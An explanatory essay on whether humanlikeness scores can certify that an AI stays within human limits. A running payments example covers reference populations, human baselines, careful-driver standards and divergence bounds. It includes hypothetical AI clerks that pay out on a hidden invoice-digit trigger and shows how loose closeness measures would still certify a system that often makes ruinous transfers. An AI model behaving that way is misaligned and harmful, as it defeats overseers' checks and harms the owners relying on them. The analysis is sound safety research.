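# Can a measure of humanlikeness certify that an AI system stays within human limits?

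## What a certificate of human limits would have to claim

Human-bounded AI is a family of proposals for making AI safer by keeping it within the range of what people do and can do. Developers would build a system that acts or thinks like a person, so that everyone else could deal with it roughly as they deal with a person. The developers would need a test of whether they had succeeded. Researchers already publish humanlikeness measures, which score how closely an AI system's behaviour matches that of a sample of people. Whether any such score could support a guarantee depends on the guarantee's terms, so an assessor has to write those down first.

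The proposals appeal to people mostly because of existing institutions. A bank caps what one clerk can pay out in a day, requires a second clerk to approve large sums, and relies on most clerks wanting to avoid prison. Each precaution depends on what people are inclined or able to do. *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), a proposal by the AI company Conjecture to build systems that reason in humanlike ways, argues that ordinary regulation likewise depends on limits to human ability, and that nobody can ensure a powerful AI system will keep to those limits. Conjecture would count its systems as successful if they could replace the people in any arrangement without drastically changing how it behaves. The company claims that we have long experience of the conditions under which human thinking works tolerably well, not that people are reliably good.

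Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, points out that lawmakers did not develop human law with superintelligent agents in mind. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that they did not design it for the small decisions of billions of AI agents either. Legislators have still begun to use human conduct as a standard for AI. Kolt notes that two state laws on the most advanced AI models, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, describe certain risks as conduct that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

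### What a system would not do and what it could not do

Suppose a firm hands its payments to an AI clerk, a system that imitates the human clerks it replaced. The AI clerk reads invoices, checks them against orders and sends money, taking a million actions a day. A huge, irreversible transfer to the wrong account would ruin the firm, and the owners decide that they can accept such a transfer at most once in a billion actions.

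At a million actions a day, each with a one-in-a-billion chance of a ruinous transfer, the firm should expect an average of one such transfer every 1,000 days. If the actions are independent of each other, the firm has a 31% chance of at least one ruinous transfer in the first year and a 63% chance within 1,000 days.

The owners could ask for two different promises. Both depend on a reference group, or reference population, which is the set of people whose behaviour or ability sets the limit. Here it is the firm's clerks. A behavioural bound is the claim that the system does nothing these people would not do, or does such things hardly more often than they do. A capability bound is the claim that the system cannot do anything they cannot do, even when someone tries to get its best performance.

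A system can stay within the behavioural bound while exceeding the capability bound. Suppose the engineers built the AI clerk from a large language model that has also learned how to break into computer networks. It pays invoices as a human clerk would in every situation the job presents. But an intruder who reaches the underlying model and gives it other instructions can still get working attack code that nobody in the accounts department could have written. A model can write very much like a layman and still have an expert's knowledge. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, report that language models simulating people struggle to "unknow" what they have learned, so it is hard to make them reproduce the difficulties a less knowledgeable person would have.

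Conversely, a system can stay within the capability bound and still break the behavioural bound. A system that is worse than any clerk at every part of the job might pay the firm's whole balance to the sender whenever an invoice number ends in a certain run of digits. Any clerk with the right password could make that payment in a few keystrokes, but no clerk would. The owners fear this kind of disaster most, and a capability bound alone would not prevent it.

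### Distributions, events, demonstrators and imitators

A behavioural bound compares how often things happen, so stating one requires some terms from probability. Faced with an invoice from a new supplier, a clerk might pay it 70 times in 100, phone the supplier 25 times and pass it to a manager 5 times. This list of possible actions, with probabilities that add up to one, is a probability distribution. An event is anything that either happens or doesn't, such as "the clerk holds back the payment". Its probability here is 30%, which is the 25% for phoning plus the 5% for passing the invoice on. An event can also span many actions. For example, forty modest transfers to one account may empty the firm's balance, just as a single large one could. A bad event is an outcome that must stay rare for the certificate to hold.

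In imitation learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by copying a person's actions, the person is called the demonstrator and the system is called the imitator. In the payments firm, the human clerks are the demonstrators and the AI clerk is the imitator.

### What a humanlikeness measure computes

To calculate most measures of humanlikeness, researchers collect behaviour from people and from the system in similar circumstances. They then turn each sample into numbers called features and calculate how far apart the two sets of numbers are.

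*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) does this for user simulators, which are AI programs that play the customer so that developers can test a customer-service agent. Its 19 features come only from the customer's side of the conversation, such as words per message, the rate of polite phrases, how much identifying information the customer gives at the start, and how often the customer lays blame. For each feature, the researchers calculated the overlap between simulated and real customers, from 0% (no shared values) to 100% (identical distributions). Their improved simulator averaged 79%, and the standard one 56%.

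The average hides wide variation between features. Real people wrote 9.2 words per turn, the improved simulator 11.4 and the standard one 54.6, so on that feature the improved simulator had an 86% overlap with real people and the standard one 16%. On the length of the customer's opening message, even the improved simulator's overlap was only 53%. Human judges did not notice the improved simulator's unevenness. Sixteen annotators, who read conversations without knowing who had written them, took the improved simulator for a person 80.4% of the time, compared with 80.0% for real people and 46.5% for the standard simulator.

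A second measure covers written language in general. In *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?*, Nieth, Gracheva and colleagues (2026) took five kinds of English text: conversation, academic introductions, how-to articles, stories and news. They had seven openly available language models write texts of the same kinds from descriptions of the human ones. They counted 67 linguistic features, such as past-tense verbs and nouns formed from verbs, and calculated a distance (the maximum mean discrepancy) that is zero only when two distributions of these features are identical.

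A model's distance from human texts means little unless we know how far human texts lie from each other. Nieth and colleagues repeatedly drew two separate batches of 600 human texts and measured the distance between them. The upper limit of these distances was about 0.0025, and every model lay further than that from the human texts in every kind of writing. *MirrorBench* (2026), which has AI judges score simulated users, sets its human ceiling by comparing a human conversation with itself. This is a weaker baseline because it leaves out the variation between people.

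Some models score close to the maximum on other measures. Kang and colleagues found that base models, meaning language models before the further training that makes them into assistants, scored 0.95 to 0.97 on MAUVE, where 1 means that samples of human and machine text are statistically indistinguishable. Assistant versions scored well below that, and Nieth and colleagues tested only models tuned to follow instructions, so the two results don't contradict each other. The choice of features also matters. When *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* replaced its 19 features with sentence embeddings, which are numerical summaries of what a text says, its trained classifier still gave the improved simulator a fairly high humanlikeness score (0.70, against 0.78 before). Yet no simulator overlapped the human sample in the embeddings. The 79% figure therefore applies only to the 19 chosen features and doesn't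 mean "79% human".

An agent can also score highly for something other than likeness. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) scores an agent by how probable its actions are under a model of human choices, so an agent that always picks the most common human response can outscore one that reproduces the variety of real people. Kang and colleagues argue that human-likeness judges have the same problem, because a program trying to fool them should give the most human-seeming reply every time, and it will beat a real person, whose replies vary.

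### From a score to a certificate

These researchers were not trying to certify safety, and what they measured is far from what the payments firm needs. The simulators in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* are explicitly told that the persona changes how they communicate but not what they want. Features designed to capture communication style would give the same scores to two AI clerks that write to suppliers in the same humanlike way, even if one of them then sends the ruinous transfer. Nieth and colleagues similarly warn that the text closest to human language need not be factually correct. The score in *HAL* (2026) separates conversations between two people (average −1.66) from conversations between a person and an AI (average −4.68) well, but neither number can be converted into a rate of bad events.

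Here, a certificate means a stated bound, along with all the information a reader needs to tell when the bound applies and how far to trust it.

| Part | What comes with the 79% overlap | What the payments certificate would state |
|---|---|---|
| Scope of situations | Customer-service conversations from one benchmark | Every combination of invoice, message and account balance the AI clerk can meet in this firm |
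| Bad events | None | An irreversible transfer, in one action or several, large enough to ruin the firm |
| Numerical limit | None: higher is better | At most one in a billion actions |
| Confidence level | None for any bad event | For example 95% |
| Assumptions | The recorded customers represent real ones | For example, that the clerks' records are accurate and nobody alters the system after the tests |

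The confidence level is easy to confuse with the numerical limit because both are probabilities, but the limit describes the AI clerk's conduct and the confidence level describes the assessor's method. If an AI clerk breaks the limit, a method with 95% confidence would pass it at most 5 times in 100. An assessor could be 95% confident of a limit of one in a thousand, which would be no use to this firm, or could assert a limit of one in a billion with hardly any confidence.

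With these parts in place, the behavioural bound fits on one line. For every situation s in scope and every bad event E:

P_AI(E | s) ≤ c · P_human(E | s)

The left side is the probability that the bad event happens when the AI system faces situation s. The right side is the probability of the same event when someone from the reference population faces s, multiplied by a number c that the certificate fixes in advance. With c = 1, the system may never be more likely than people to cause the bad event, and with c = 2 it may be up to twice as likely. If people would never cause the event, the right side is zero for any c, so the system must never cause it either.

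The claim is hard to establish mostly because it covers "every situation" and "every bad event". An average can be as high as 79% even when one feature matches badly, as opening messages did at 53%. The formula doesn't average across situations, so the claim is false if there is even one in which the AI clerk is too likely to send the ruinous transfer.

In another respect the formula requires less than a humanlikeness measure does, because it applies in only one direction. An AI clerk that passed every difficult invoice to a manager might satisfy it easily, even though a person clearly wouldn't behave that way. The formula does not depend on likeness in harmless matters, such as sentence length or politeness.

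The closest published theory to this formula is in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021). Their imitator keeps many candidate models of the demonstrator. At each step, it gives each possible action the lowest probability assigned by any model that still fits the evidence well. When these models disagree, the lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act instead. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting the whole time, its probability under the imitator also has an upper limit. The proof does not assume that the world can be reset after a mistake, which matters for an irreversible payment.

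In an example of the method, a travel agent picks restaurants for three fussy clients, each of whom leaves for good once the recommendations clearly stop fitting. Over 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client left. This toy example had about half a million candidate models, and the true demonstrator was certain to be one of them. The theorem similarly assumes that the demonstrator's way of acting belongs to a known list of possibilities, though the list may be infinite. It also assumes that a human stays on call. A certificate based on the theorem would have to state both assumptions.

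Even a perfect imitator might not satisfy the payments firm, because the formula limits the AI clerk's risk only relative to the human clerks' risk, while the owners' tolerance is an absolute number. The owners need c · P_human to be at most one in a billion. If human clerks would send a ruinous transfer once in ten billion actions, c could be as high as 10. If they would do so once in a hundred million actions, an AI clerk that matched them exactly, with c = 1, would exceed the tolerance tenfold. At a million actions a day, the firm could then expect a disaster about every 100 days.

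## Choosing which humans set the limit

An assessor can't calculate P_human, the human side of the behavioural bound, without saying who the humans are. The payments firm could choose its own clerks, professional clerks in general, the adult public or one trusted employee. Each choice gives a different certificate, even if the AI clerk stays the same.

### From the average adult to one trusted clerk

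Using the average adult as the reference sets a strict limit on an AI system's capabilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education. People and systems would attempt the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Researchers would then report what share of the people each system outperforms on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. The comparison is meant to track progress toward artificial general intelligence, but an assessor could also use it to set a limit. An AI clerk limited to the abilities of the median adult in such a sample could not write code for cyberattacks, because the median adult can't.

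The average adult is a poor choice for setting a behavioural bound. Most adults have never processed a supplier's invoice, so an AI clerk would pass certification even if it fell for forged invoices as often as a beginner does.

Qualified experts have the opposite strengths. An experienced clerk spots most forgeries, so an AI clerk held to that standard must do so too. But experienced clerks also know which payments nobody checks, and a capability limit based on them lets the system know this too. This matters more in fields where expertise is dangerous. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity test of what AI agents can do in biology, takes its human scores from people with a doctorate in molecular biology, computational biology or a similar field, or equivalent industry experience. A system that stayed within their limits could still help a poisoner as much as a trained biologist could.

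The firm might instead name one person, say a clerk with a clean record over 20 years. The certificate would then mean that the AI clerk does what she does. The owners can interview her, check her finances and go through her past payments, none of which they can do for a population. But the AI clerk would have her blind spots, such as a type of fraud she has never met. Her record is also short for this purpose. At 200 payments a day and 250 working days a year, she has made a million payments, as many as the AI clerk makes in a day. The owners want at most one disaster in a billion actions. How much a clean record of any length can prove is a separate statistical question.

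### "Any human" and the best human at each task

A promise that a system "does nothing a person would not do" is easy to read as "nothing that no living person would do". On that reading, P_human becomes the highest probability found in anyone alive:

P_human(E | s) = the maximum, over all people h, of P_h(E | s)

Some person, given the firm's passwords, would send the whole balance to his own account with probability close to one. With c = 1, the AI clerk could therefore do the same nearly every time and keep its certificate. The same goes for murder and mass killing, since people have committed both. Even the AI clerk that pays out the firm's balance when an invoice number ends in certain digits might pass, because a bribed human clerk could treat those digits as a signal.

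For capability, "any human" means the best human at each task. This is a real limit, but a much higher one than it sounds. Compare two claims:

- For every task, some person performs at least as well as the system.
- Some person performs at least as well as the system on every task.

A system that equals the best programmer, the best forger and the best negotiator satisfies the first claim but not the second, because no single person is all three. Human criminals who need several rare skills have to recruit accomplices, who may refuse, make mistakes or go to the police. A system that has all the skills itself needs no accomplices, so a firm that relies on conspiracies being difficult would lose that protection.

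Researchers often use this composite champion for good reasons of their own. *TasteVal* (2026), which tests how well AI systems choose research experiments, has at least two experts attempt each task and uses the best attempt as the expert baseline. Burnell and colleagues describe a hypothetical system that reaches the 99th percentile of their human sample in all ten faculties. Only one person in 10^20 would do so if the faculties were independent. The true proportion must be far higher because they are not, but a rule that capped each faculty separately at the 99th percentile would still allow a combination of abilities that probably no person has.

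### What "human level" means on one test

The puzzle test ARC-AGI-2 shows how much a human limit can depend on the group chosen to set it. Each puzzle gives a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that 407 people tried candidate puzzles in 90-minute sessions in a conference room. The designers kept a puzzle only if at least two people solved all or part of it within two attempts.

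The average human score on the ARC-AGI-2 test is 60%, according to *ARC-AGI-2*, a guide by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a lower figure for the 120 puzzles used to rank AI systems on the public leaderboard. Nine or ten people tried each of those puzzles, and an average of about 4.8 solved it.

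| What counts as the human score | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles solved by at least two testers | 100% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Success rate averaged puzzle by puzzle | 75% | Chollet and colleagues |
| All attempts pooled, as reported after selection | 66% | Chollet and colleagues |
| All attempts during testing, including at rejected puzzles | 62% | Chollet and colleagues |
| Average human score | 60% | Epoch AI |
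| Estimated average on the 120 leaderboard puzzles | 53% or lower | *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* |

According to the LessWrong post, Google's Gemini Deep Think scored 85%. That is well above the average tester but well below the 100% that the leaderboard lists for a "human panel", so whether the system exceeds human ability depends on which human score is used for comparison. The post's author knows of nobody who has scored 100%.

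A panel can reach 100% even if none of its members is exceptional. Suppose nine people each have a 60% chance of solving each puzzle, independently. Each person would miss about 48 of 120 puzzles, but at least two of the nine would solve all but about one puzzle in 260. The designers' selection then removed the puzzles that fewer than two people solved. Selection can also let through puzzles that few people can solve. If only one person in nine could solve a certain puzzle, at least two of nine testers would still solve it 26% of the time.

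The limit for "any human" also rises with the number of people tested. *H-ARC* (2024) gave puzzles from an earlier version of the test to people recruited online, about ten per puzzle, and 98.8% of the puzzles were solved by at least one person. Its authors expect that the figure would have been higher with 1,000 people per puzzle. Burnell and colleagues mention the same difficulty when they discuss the top score in a sample, because the uncertainty of a maximum is hard to estimate. In *ARCANA* (2026), a test of analogical reasoning with six human participants, the average score was 69%, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. One task depended on Kepler's second law, about the motion of planets, which only one participant knew. If someone else had taken that person's place, the task might have counted as beyond human ability.

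An assessor can check the second claim, that a single person matches the system on every task, only if the same people take every test. The ARC-AGI-2 data can't be used for this because its 407 testers made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, or about 33 per tester, so nobody knows what any of them would have scored on the whole set.

### Who sits the human tests

Human baselines, the scores that researchers collect from people for comparison with AI, vary widely in how many people are tested and how carefully. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, asks developers to state how many people took part, what qualifications they had, what resources they could use and how the developers recruited them. It also asks developers to report any differences between the human test and the AI test.

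*ABC-Bench* is fairly thorough on recruitment. Its researchers checked CVs, required at least two years' experience with the programming language Python, and paid $200 for each finished task, with a five-hour limit. They banned AI use and enforced the ban with screenshots and by comparing answers with AI-written ones. *SciPredict* (2026), which asks people and models to predict the results of experiments, matched experts to tasks in their own field. About 74% of these experts had doctorates and 8% had only a bachelor's degree, so "expert" covers quite a range of qualifications even within one study.

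*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) is one of the largest efforts, with more than 800 attempts by skilled professionals, totalling 2,529 hours. On the longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. For 21 of the 169 tasks, the researchers had no human attempt to use, so they estimated how long a person would take. *TasteVal* recruited 24 experts, who had to design experiments and interpret results without AI, but an AI system, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, did the coding for them. This allows a fair comparison with AI systems that use the same coder, but the human limit it measures is that of a person with an AI assistant.

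Motivation affects scores as well. The ARC-AGI-2 testers received $115 to $150 for attending and $5 for each puzzle solved. According to the LessWrong post, people paid this way and given 90 minutes earn the most by skipping hard puzzles. Chollet and colleagues found no clear relationship between performance and any background the testers reported, including programming skill and experience with puzzles. Recruiting by CV might therefore not have found the best solvers.

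Low human scores usually make AI look better, because they are easier to beat. But when human scores are used to cap an AI's capability, low scores set the limit too low, and a system within human limits may fail. The dangerous mistake is setting the limit too high, which an assessor can do by picking the best attempt at each task or by giving people tools they wouldn't normally have.

All of these samples are too small to provide much information about rare misconduct. If one person in 100,000 had some dangerous tendency, even a random group of 407 would have only a 0.4% chance of including anyone with it.

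### A new clerk for every action

Suppose that one clerk in 100,000 would steal given the opportunity, and that every action offers one. An AI clerk trained on the records of many clerks might in effect draw a new clerk at random for each action and do what that clerk would do. If it took a million actions a day, it would draw about ten thieves daily, and the chance of a day without theft would be about one in 22,000.

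Now suppose that the AI clerk always copies the same randomly chosen person. There is one chance in 100,000 that this person is a thief, in which case all million of the day's actions are thefts. The average is again ten thefts a day, but because one large theft is enough to ruin the firm, the number that matters is the 99.999% chance of no thefts at all. The firm can raise that chance by vetting, since there is only one person to vet, but any fault the vetting misses will appear in everything the system does.

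A certificate that covers only one action at a time can't distinguish these two systems. In both, each action has a one-in-100,000 chance of being a theft, the same as if a randomly picked human clerk had done it, so both satisfy the bound with c = 1. They differ when the bad event is "at least one theft in a million actions". One randomly picked human clerk who does all million actions has a one-in-100,000 chance of this. The AI clerk that keeps drawing new people has a 99.995% chance, so c would have to be almost 100,000. The certificate should therefore define bad events over a whole period of work and compare the system with one person who does all of that work.

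A humanlikeness measure can give a mixture a better score than its components. In *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026) aimed to make simulated users as varied as real ones. They had a language model describe the user's behaviour in each of 5,000 real conversations and in the matching simulated ones. They then grouped similar descriptions into 500 clusters and compared how often real and simulated users fell into each. On a scale where zero is a perfect match, two sets of real users scored 0.028 against each other on coding tasks, while the closest of 24 simulators scored 0.246 against real users. Combining two simulators with complementary behaviour matched real users more closely than either did alone.

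This is sensible for testing an assistant on many kinds of customer, but for the payments firm it would reward the wrong system. The method treats each conversation separately, so it wouldn't show whether a simulator keeps the same character from one conversation to the next. It also penalizes a simulator for leaving out something that real users do. If one clerk in 100,000 is a thief, an AI clerk that never acted like the thief would be slightly less like the population of clerks, but much better for the firm.

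### When the human rate is already too high

If clerks picked at random stole once in 100,000 actions, they would exceed the owners' tolerance by a factor of 10,000, so the certificate would need c = 0.0001. Evidence that the system behaves like people does not support a c that small. If the system also stole as often as the clerks, it would exceed the owners' tolerance too.

Before measuring likeness, the assessor has to find out how often people cause the harm in question, and existing records may understate this. If a firm's clerks worked with payment caps, second signatures and the threat of prison, their record shows only how often people steal under those conditions. A firm that removes the second signature because its AI clerk "behaves like our staff" needs the theft rate for staff whose payments nobody checks, which it has probably never observed.

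Road traffic is an example of an unacceptable human rate. In *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation on safety principles for self-driving vehicles, the British government cites human error as a contributory factor in 88% of recorded road collisions in 2020. A self-driving car that reproduced the behaviour of drivers in general would also reproduce those errors.

### The careful and competent driver

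Regulators have responded by choosing a higher human standard. The law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland considered three standards for self-driving vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident through their own fault, or safer overall than the average driver. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for at least the level of "careful and competent human drivers". According to the consultation, this is higher than the average, which includes people who are drunk, distracted or able to drive well but not always willing to. The act also requires the principles to aim for safer roads overall than there would be without the vehicles.

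The same idea is entering international rules. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that in June a UN forum approved a regulation requiring automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver's. The regulation is not yet in force. Under a notice the United Nations (2026) issued on 30 July, it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object.

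It is much easier to agree on the phrase than to say who the careful driver is. An earlier call for evidence in Britain produced no clear definition, so the government proposes to test for behaviours such as controlling the vehicle, anticipating hazards and obeying traffic rules. The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete definition, under which the careful driver is one good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the UN guidance treats the careful driver as a general concept. Manufacturers have to explain how they apply it, and no method is presumed better than the others.

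A careful driver is a more desirable reference than an average one, but harder to measure. The consultation cites research by Waymo, the self-driving car company, which found that its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers over 56.7 million miles. There is no similar crash count for careful drivers, because accident statistics don't sort drivers by how carefully they usually drive.

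One way around this is to define the careful driver as a computer model. UN Regulation 157, an existing rule for automated lane keeping, contains two such models. The first detects that a car in the next lane is cutting in once the car strays more than 0.375 metres from the centre of its lane. The model takes another 1.15 seconds to react, and brakes only if a collision is less than two seconds away. The regulation gives no source for these values. The second model brakes in proportion to the degree of danger.

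Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024), in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*, tested both models on 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. They reconstructed each event on a computer and replaced the real driver's braking with the model's. The model with fixed thresholds generally braked later than the real drivers had, and it crashed in three of the 38 events. The other model braked substantially earlier than the drivers, which the researchers considered overly careful. The crash comparison favours the humans, because near-crashes are by definition events in which the driver avoided a crash. The differences in timing are harder to dismiss, and they show that a regulator can adopt a model of a "careful human" that doesn't behave like one. Outperforming the late-braking model would therefore show little about how a car compares with careful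 people.

Excessive caution also causes problems. One respondent to the British call for evidence warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around vehicles that drive too cautiously. The 2023 survey *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* says that a reference driver should spot a risk early enough to avoid reacting more intensely than necessary. The payments firm has the same problem if its AI clerk refers every invoice to a manager.

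The Dutch approach looks the most useful for the firm because it selects real people by an existing qualification. The firm's equivalent might be clerks whom the auditors trust to approve other people's payments. The assessor could then study how those clerks behave instead of inventing a model of carefulness.

### Learning from an expert's caution

A careful expert's record contains few or no disasters, so an imitator sees hardly any examples of what the expert is trying to avoid. In *Imitating careful experts to avoid catastrophic events*, Hanslope and Aitchison (2023) suggest using the expert's caution as evidence. They use inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program watches someone act and infers which outcomes that person values or dislikes. Usually many explanations fit the same behavior. For example, someone avoiding a puddle may take the same path as someone avoiding a minefield.

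The test was a small grid with a cliff along one edge and a goal at the end of the cliff. Moves sometimes went in a random direction, but a player could accept a penalty to be more careful. At carefulness level k, a move went as intended with probability 1 − 2^(−k), which is 50% at level 1, 87.5% at level 3 and 99.9% at level 10. The penalty rose in proportion to k. Someone who accepts a large penalty to be careful near the cliff must think the fall is very bad, and the size of the penalty indicates how bad they think it is.

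A standard method that ignored carefulness found the cliff after 10,000 simulated games but greatly underestimated the penalty for falling. A method that included carefulness needed only 100 games by a simulated expert to recover how severe the penalty was. When one author played 10 games himself, this method again inferred a severe penalty, though its estimates varied considerably. The standard method also used different learning rules and a simpler version of the grid, so carefulness may not explain the whole difference.

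At the payments firm, the signal might be the extra minutes a clerk spends on certain transfers, or a phone call to the bank before releasing one. Hanslope and Aitchison suggest speed as a possible stand-in, but in their experiment the player set the level of care explicitly by holding down a key. The method estimates how bad an outcome is, but the owners need to know how often it will happen. An expert is also careful only about dangers she recognises. If a forged invoice looks genuine to the clerk, she pays it as quickly as any other, and an AI clerk that learns from her timing would treat it as safe.

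## Choosing a measure of closeness that restrains rare events

Suppose the payments firm uses the clerks its auditors trust as its reference, and these clerks would send a ruinous transfer once in a billion actions, the highest rate the owners can accept. An AI clerk has learned from their records, and an assessor reports that it behaves very much as they do. How many ruinous transfers this rules out depends on whether the assessor measured average-case closeness, which is a match over typical behaviour taken together, or worst-case closeness, which is a match for every event, however rare.

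Several standard measures turn closeness into a number, and each implies a different limit on the AI clerk's disasters. The comparison here assumes that the assessor knows the exact probability of every action for the clerks and for the AI clerk. In practice, an assessor has to estimate these probabilities from a limited number of tests.

### Total variation distance

Total variation distance, written d, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Take the earlier clerk, who pays 70 new suppliers' invoices in 100, phones about 25 and passes on 5. If an AI clerk pays 69 and phones about 26, d is 0.01. Since no event's probability can differ by more than d, we have:

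P_AI(E) ≤ P_human(E) + d

For the ruinous transfer, the right side is one in a billion plus 0.01, or about 1%. An AI clerk could reach that rate by paying 69 invoices in 100 instead of 70 and sending the firm's balance to a stranger in the remaining case. At a million actions a day, it could send 10,000 ruinous transfers daily and stay within the limit, and the firm should expect the first within about ten seconds of switching it on. The AI clerk's distance from the human clerk would be 0.01, the same as if it had made a phone call in that remaining case instead, because d depends only on how much probability moves, not on where it goes.

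How rare the event is among humans makes no difference here. If the clerks sent ruinous transfers once in a billion billion actions, or never, the AI clerk's limit would still be 1%. To guarantee no more than two disasters in a billion actions, the assessor would have to show that d is at most one in a billion, which is no easier than measuring the disaster rate directly.

Many humanlikeness scores have this weakness. If "overlap" has its usual meaning, the shared area of two distributions, it equals 1 − d. The improved simulator in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* achieved an overlap of 86% on the number of words per message, which would then be a distance of 0.14 on that feature. The distance over the system's whole behaviour can't be smaller than this, but it can be much larger, because two clerks who write equally long messages may still do different things with the money.

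### The two directions of KL divergence

KL divergence is an average log-ratio of two distributions' probabilities, measured in nats when the logarithms are natural ones. Its value depends on which distribution comes first, because that one supplies the weights for the average. With the AI clerk first, it is:

KL(AI‖human) = the sum, over all actions a, of P_AI(a) · ln(P_AI(a) / P_human(a))

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, explain the KL divergence in terms of evidence. An observer watches a series of actions and wonders which of two systems is producing them. If it is the first, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for the first system over the second that the observer should expect to get.

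To find out what a small KL divergence implies for the ruinous transfer, sort all actions into two outcomes, "ruinous transfer" and "anything else". Merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence, so a limit that holds for the full list of actions also holds for these two. Write p for the AI clerk's probability of a ruinous transfer and h for the human clerks'. Then:

p · ln(p/h) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − h)) ≤ KL(AI‖human)

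If h is one in a billion and the KL divergence is 0.1 nats, the largest p that satisfies the inequality is about 0.0068. At that value, the first term is about 0.107 and the second is about −0.007. The AI clerk could therefore still send a ruinous transfer in about 0.7% of its actions.

This limit is so weak because the formula uses only the logarithm of the ratio. The AI clerk is 6.8 million times as likely as a person to cause the disaster, but the logarithm of 6.8 million is only 15.7, and the formula multiplies that by a small p. Making the event rarer among humans barely tightens the limit. If human clerks caused it once in 10^20 actions, a limit of 0.1 nats would still allow the AI clerk a rate of 0.26%.

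But if the human probability is exactly zero, the ratio is infinite for any p above zero, so any finite KL(AI‖human) rules the event out completely. Cohen and colleagues value KL divergence partly for this reason. They also write that limiting it keeps very bad outcomes very unlikely if those outcomes are unlikely under the comparison policy. That is true if the limit is tight enough, but the payments firm would need an extremely tight one. If people cause one disaster in a billion actions, holding the AI clerk to one in 100 million would require a KL(AI‖human) of at most about 0.000000014 nats.

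With the humans first, the average runs over what people do, and the result is worse. Suppose the clerks would never send a ruinous transfer, so that h is zero. The two-outcome formula shrinks to −ln(1 − p), and if KL(human‖AI) is 0.1 nats, then:

p ≤ 1 − e^(−0.1) ≈ 0.095

An AI clerk could therefore devote 9.5% of its actions to something no human clerk would ever do. The figure is practically the same if h is one in a billion instead of zero.

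Unfortunately, imitation training reduces this second direction, KL(human‖AI). Usually, the system takes a situation from the records and assigns a probability to each possible action. The training program then penalises it by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what the human did. Averaged over many records, the penalty equals KL(human‖AI) plus a fixed amount that reflects how much the clerks' own actions vary. An act that no clerk committed never appears in the records, so training can only discourage it indirectly. If the AI clerk assigns 9.5% of its probability to ruinous transfers, it has 9.5% less for the things clerks do, and its average penalty rises by 0.1 nats. Cohen and colleagues note that a small divergence in this direction is typically all one can expect from a system trained to imitate.

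An assessor also cannot combine two KL limits as if they were distances. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a simple example. Suppose a trusted clerk never sends a ruinous transfer, her imitator sends one in 5% of cases, and a third system copies the imitator perfectly. The clerk's divergence from the imitator is about 0.05 nats and the third system's is zero, but the third system's divergence from the clerk is infinite.

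### Rényi divergence and the likelihood-ratio bound

Rényi divergence is a family of measures with an adjustable setting, the order α, that determines how much the largest ratios count. For any order above 1:

D_α(AI‖human) = 1/(α − 1) · ln(the sum, over all actions a, of P_AI(a)^α / P_human(a)^(α−1))

Rényi divergence approaches KL(AI‖human) as α approaches 1, and the logarithm of the largest ratio of AI to human probability as α grows without limit. Increasing α from 1 therefore moves it from an average-case measure of closeness toward a worst-case one.

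With order 2 and a divergence of 0.1 nats, the same two-outcome calculation gives a largest p of very nearly the square root of (e^0.1 − 1) · h, or about one in 98,000 for the ruinous transfer. This is far below the 0.7% that KL divergence allows with the same number of nats, but it still allows about ten disasters in a million actions. The limit falls to about eight in a billion with order 10, and to 1.1 in a billion with infinite order.

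A likelihood-ratio bound drops the logarithm and limits the largest ratio directly. If no single action is more than c times as probable for the AI clerk as for the humans, then adding up the actions that make up an event shows that no event is more than c times as probable either. The payments certificate has to state this behavioural bound. With c = 10, the AI clerk would send a ruinous transfer at most once in 100 million actions, or about once every 100 days, which is ten times the owners' tolerance. The human clerks already use up the whole tolerance, so the certificate would need c = 1.

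| Measure and its value | Highest possible rate of ruinous transfers | Expected number in a million actions |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence, humans first, 0.1 nats | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| Total variation distance, 0.01 | 1% | 10,000 |
| KL divergence, AI first, 0.1 nats | 0.7% | 6,800 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2, AI first, 0.1 nats | 1 in 98,000 | 10 |
| Rényi divergence of order 10, AI first, 0.1 nats | 8 in a billion | 0.008 |
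| Likelihood-ratio bound, c = 10 | 1 in 100 million | 0.01 |

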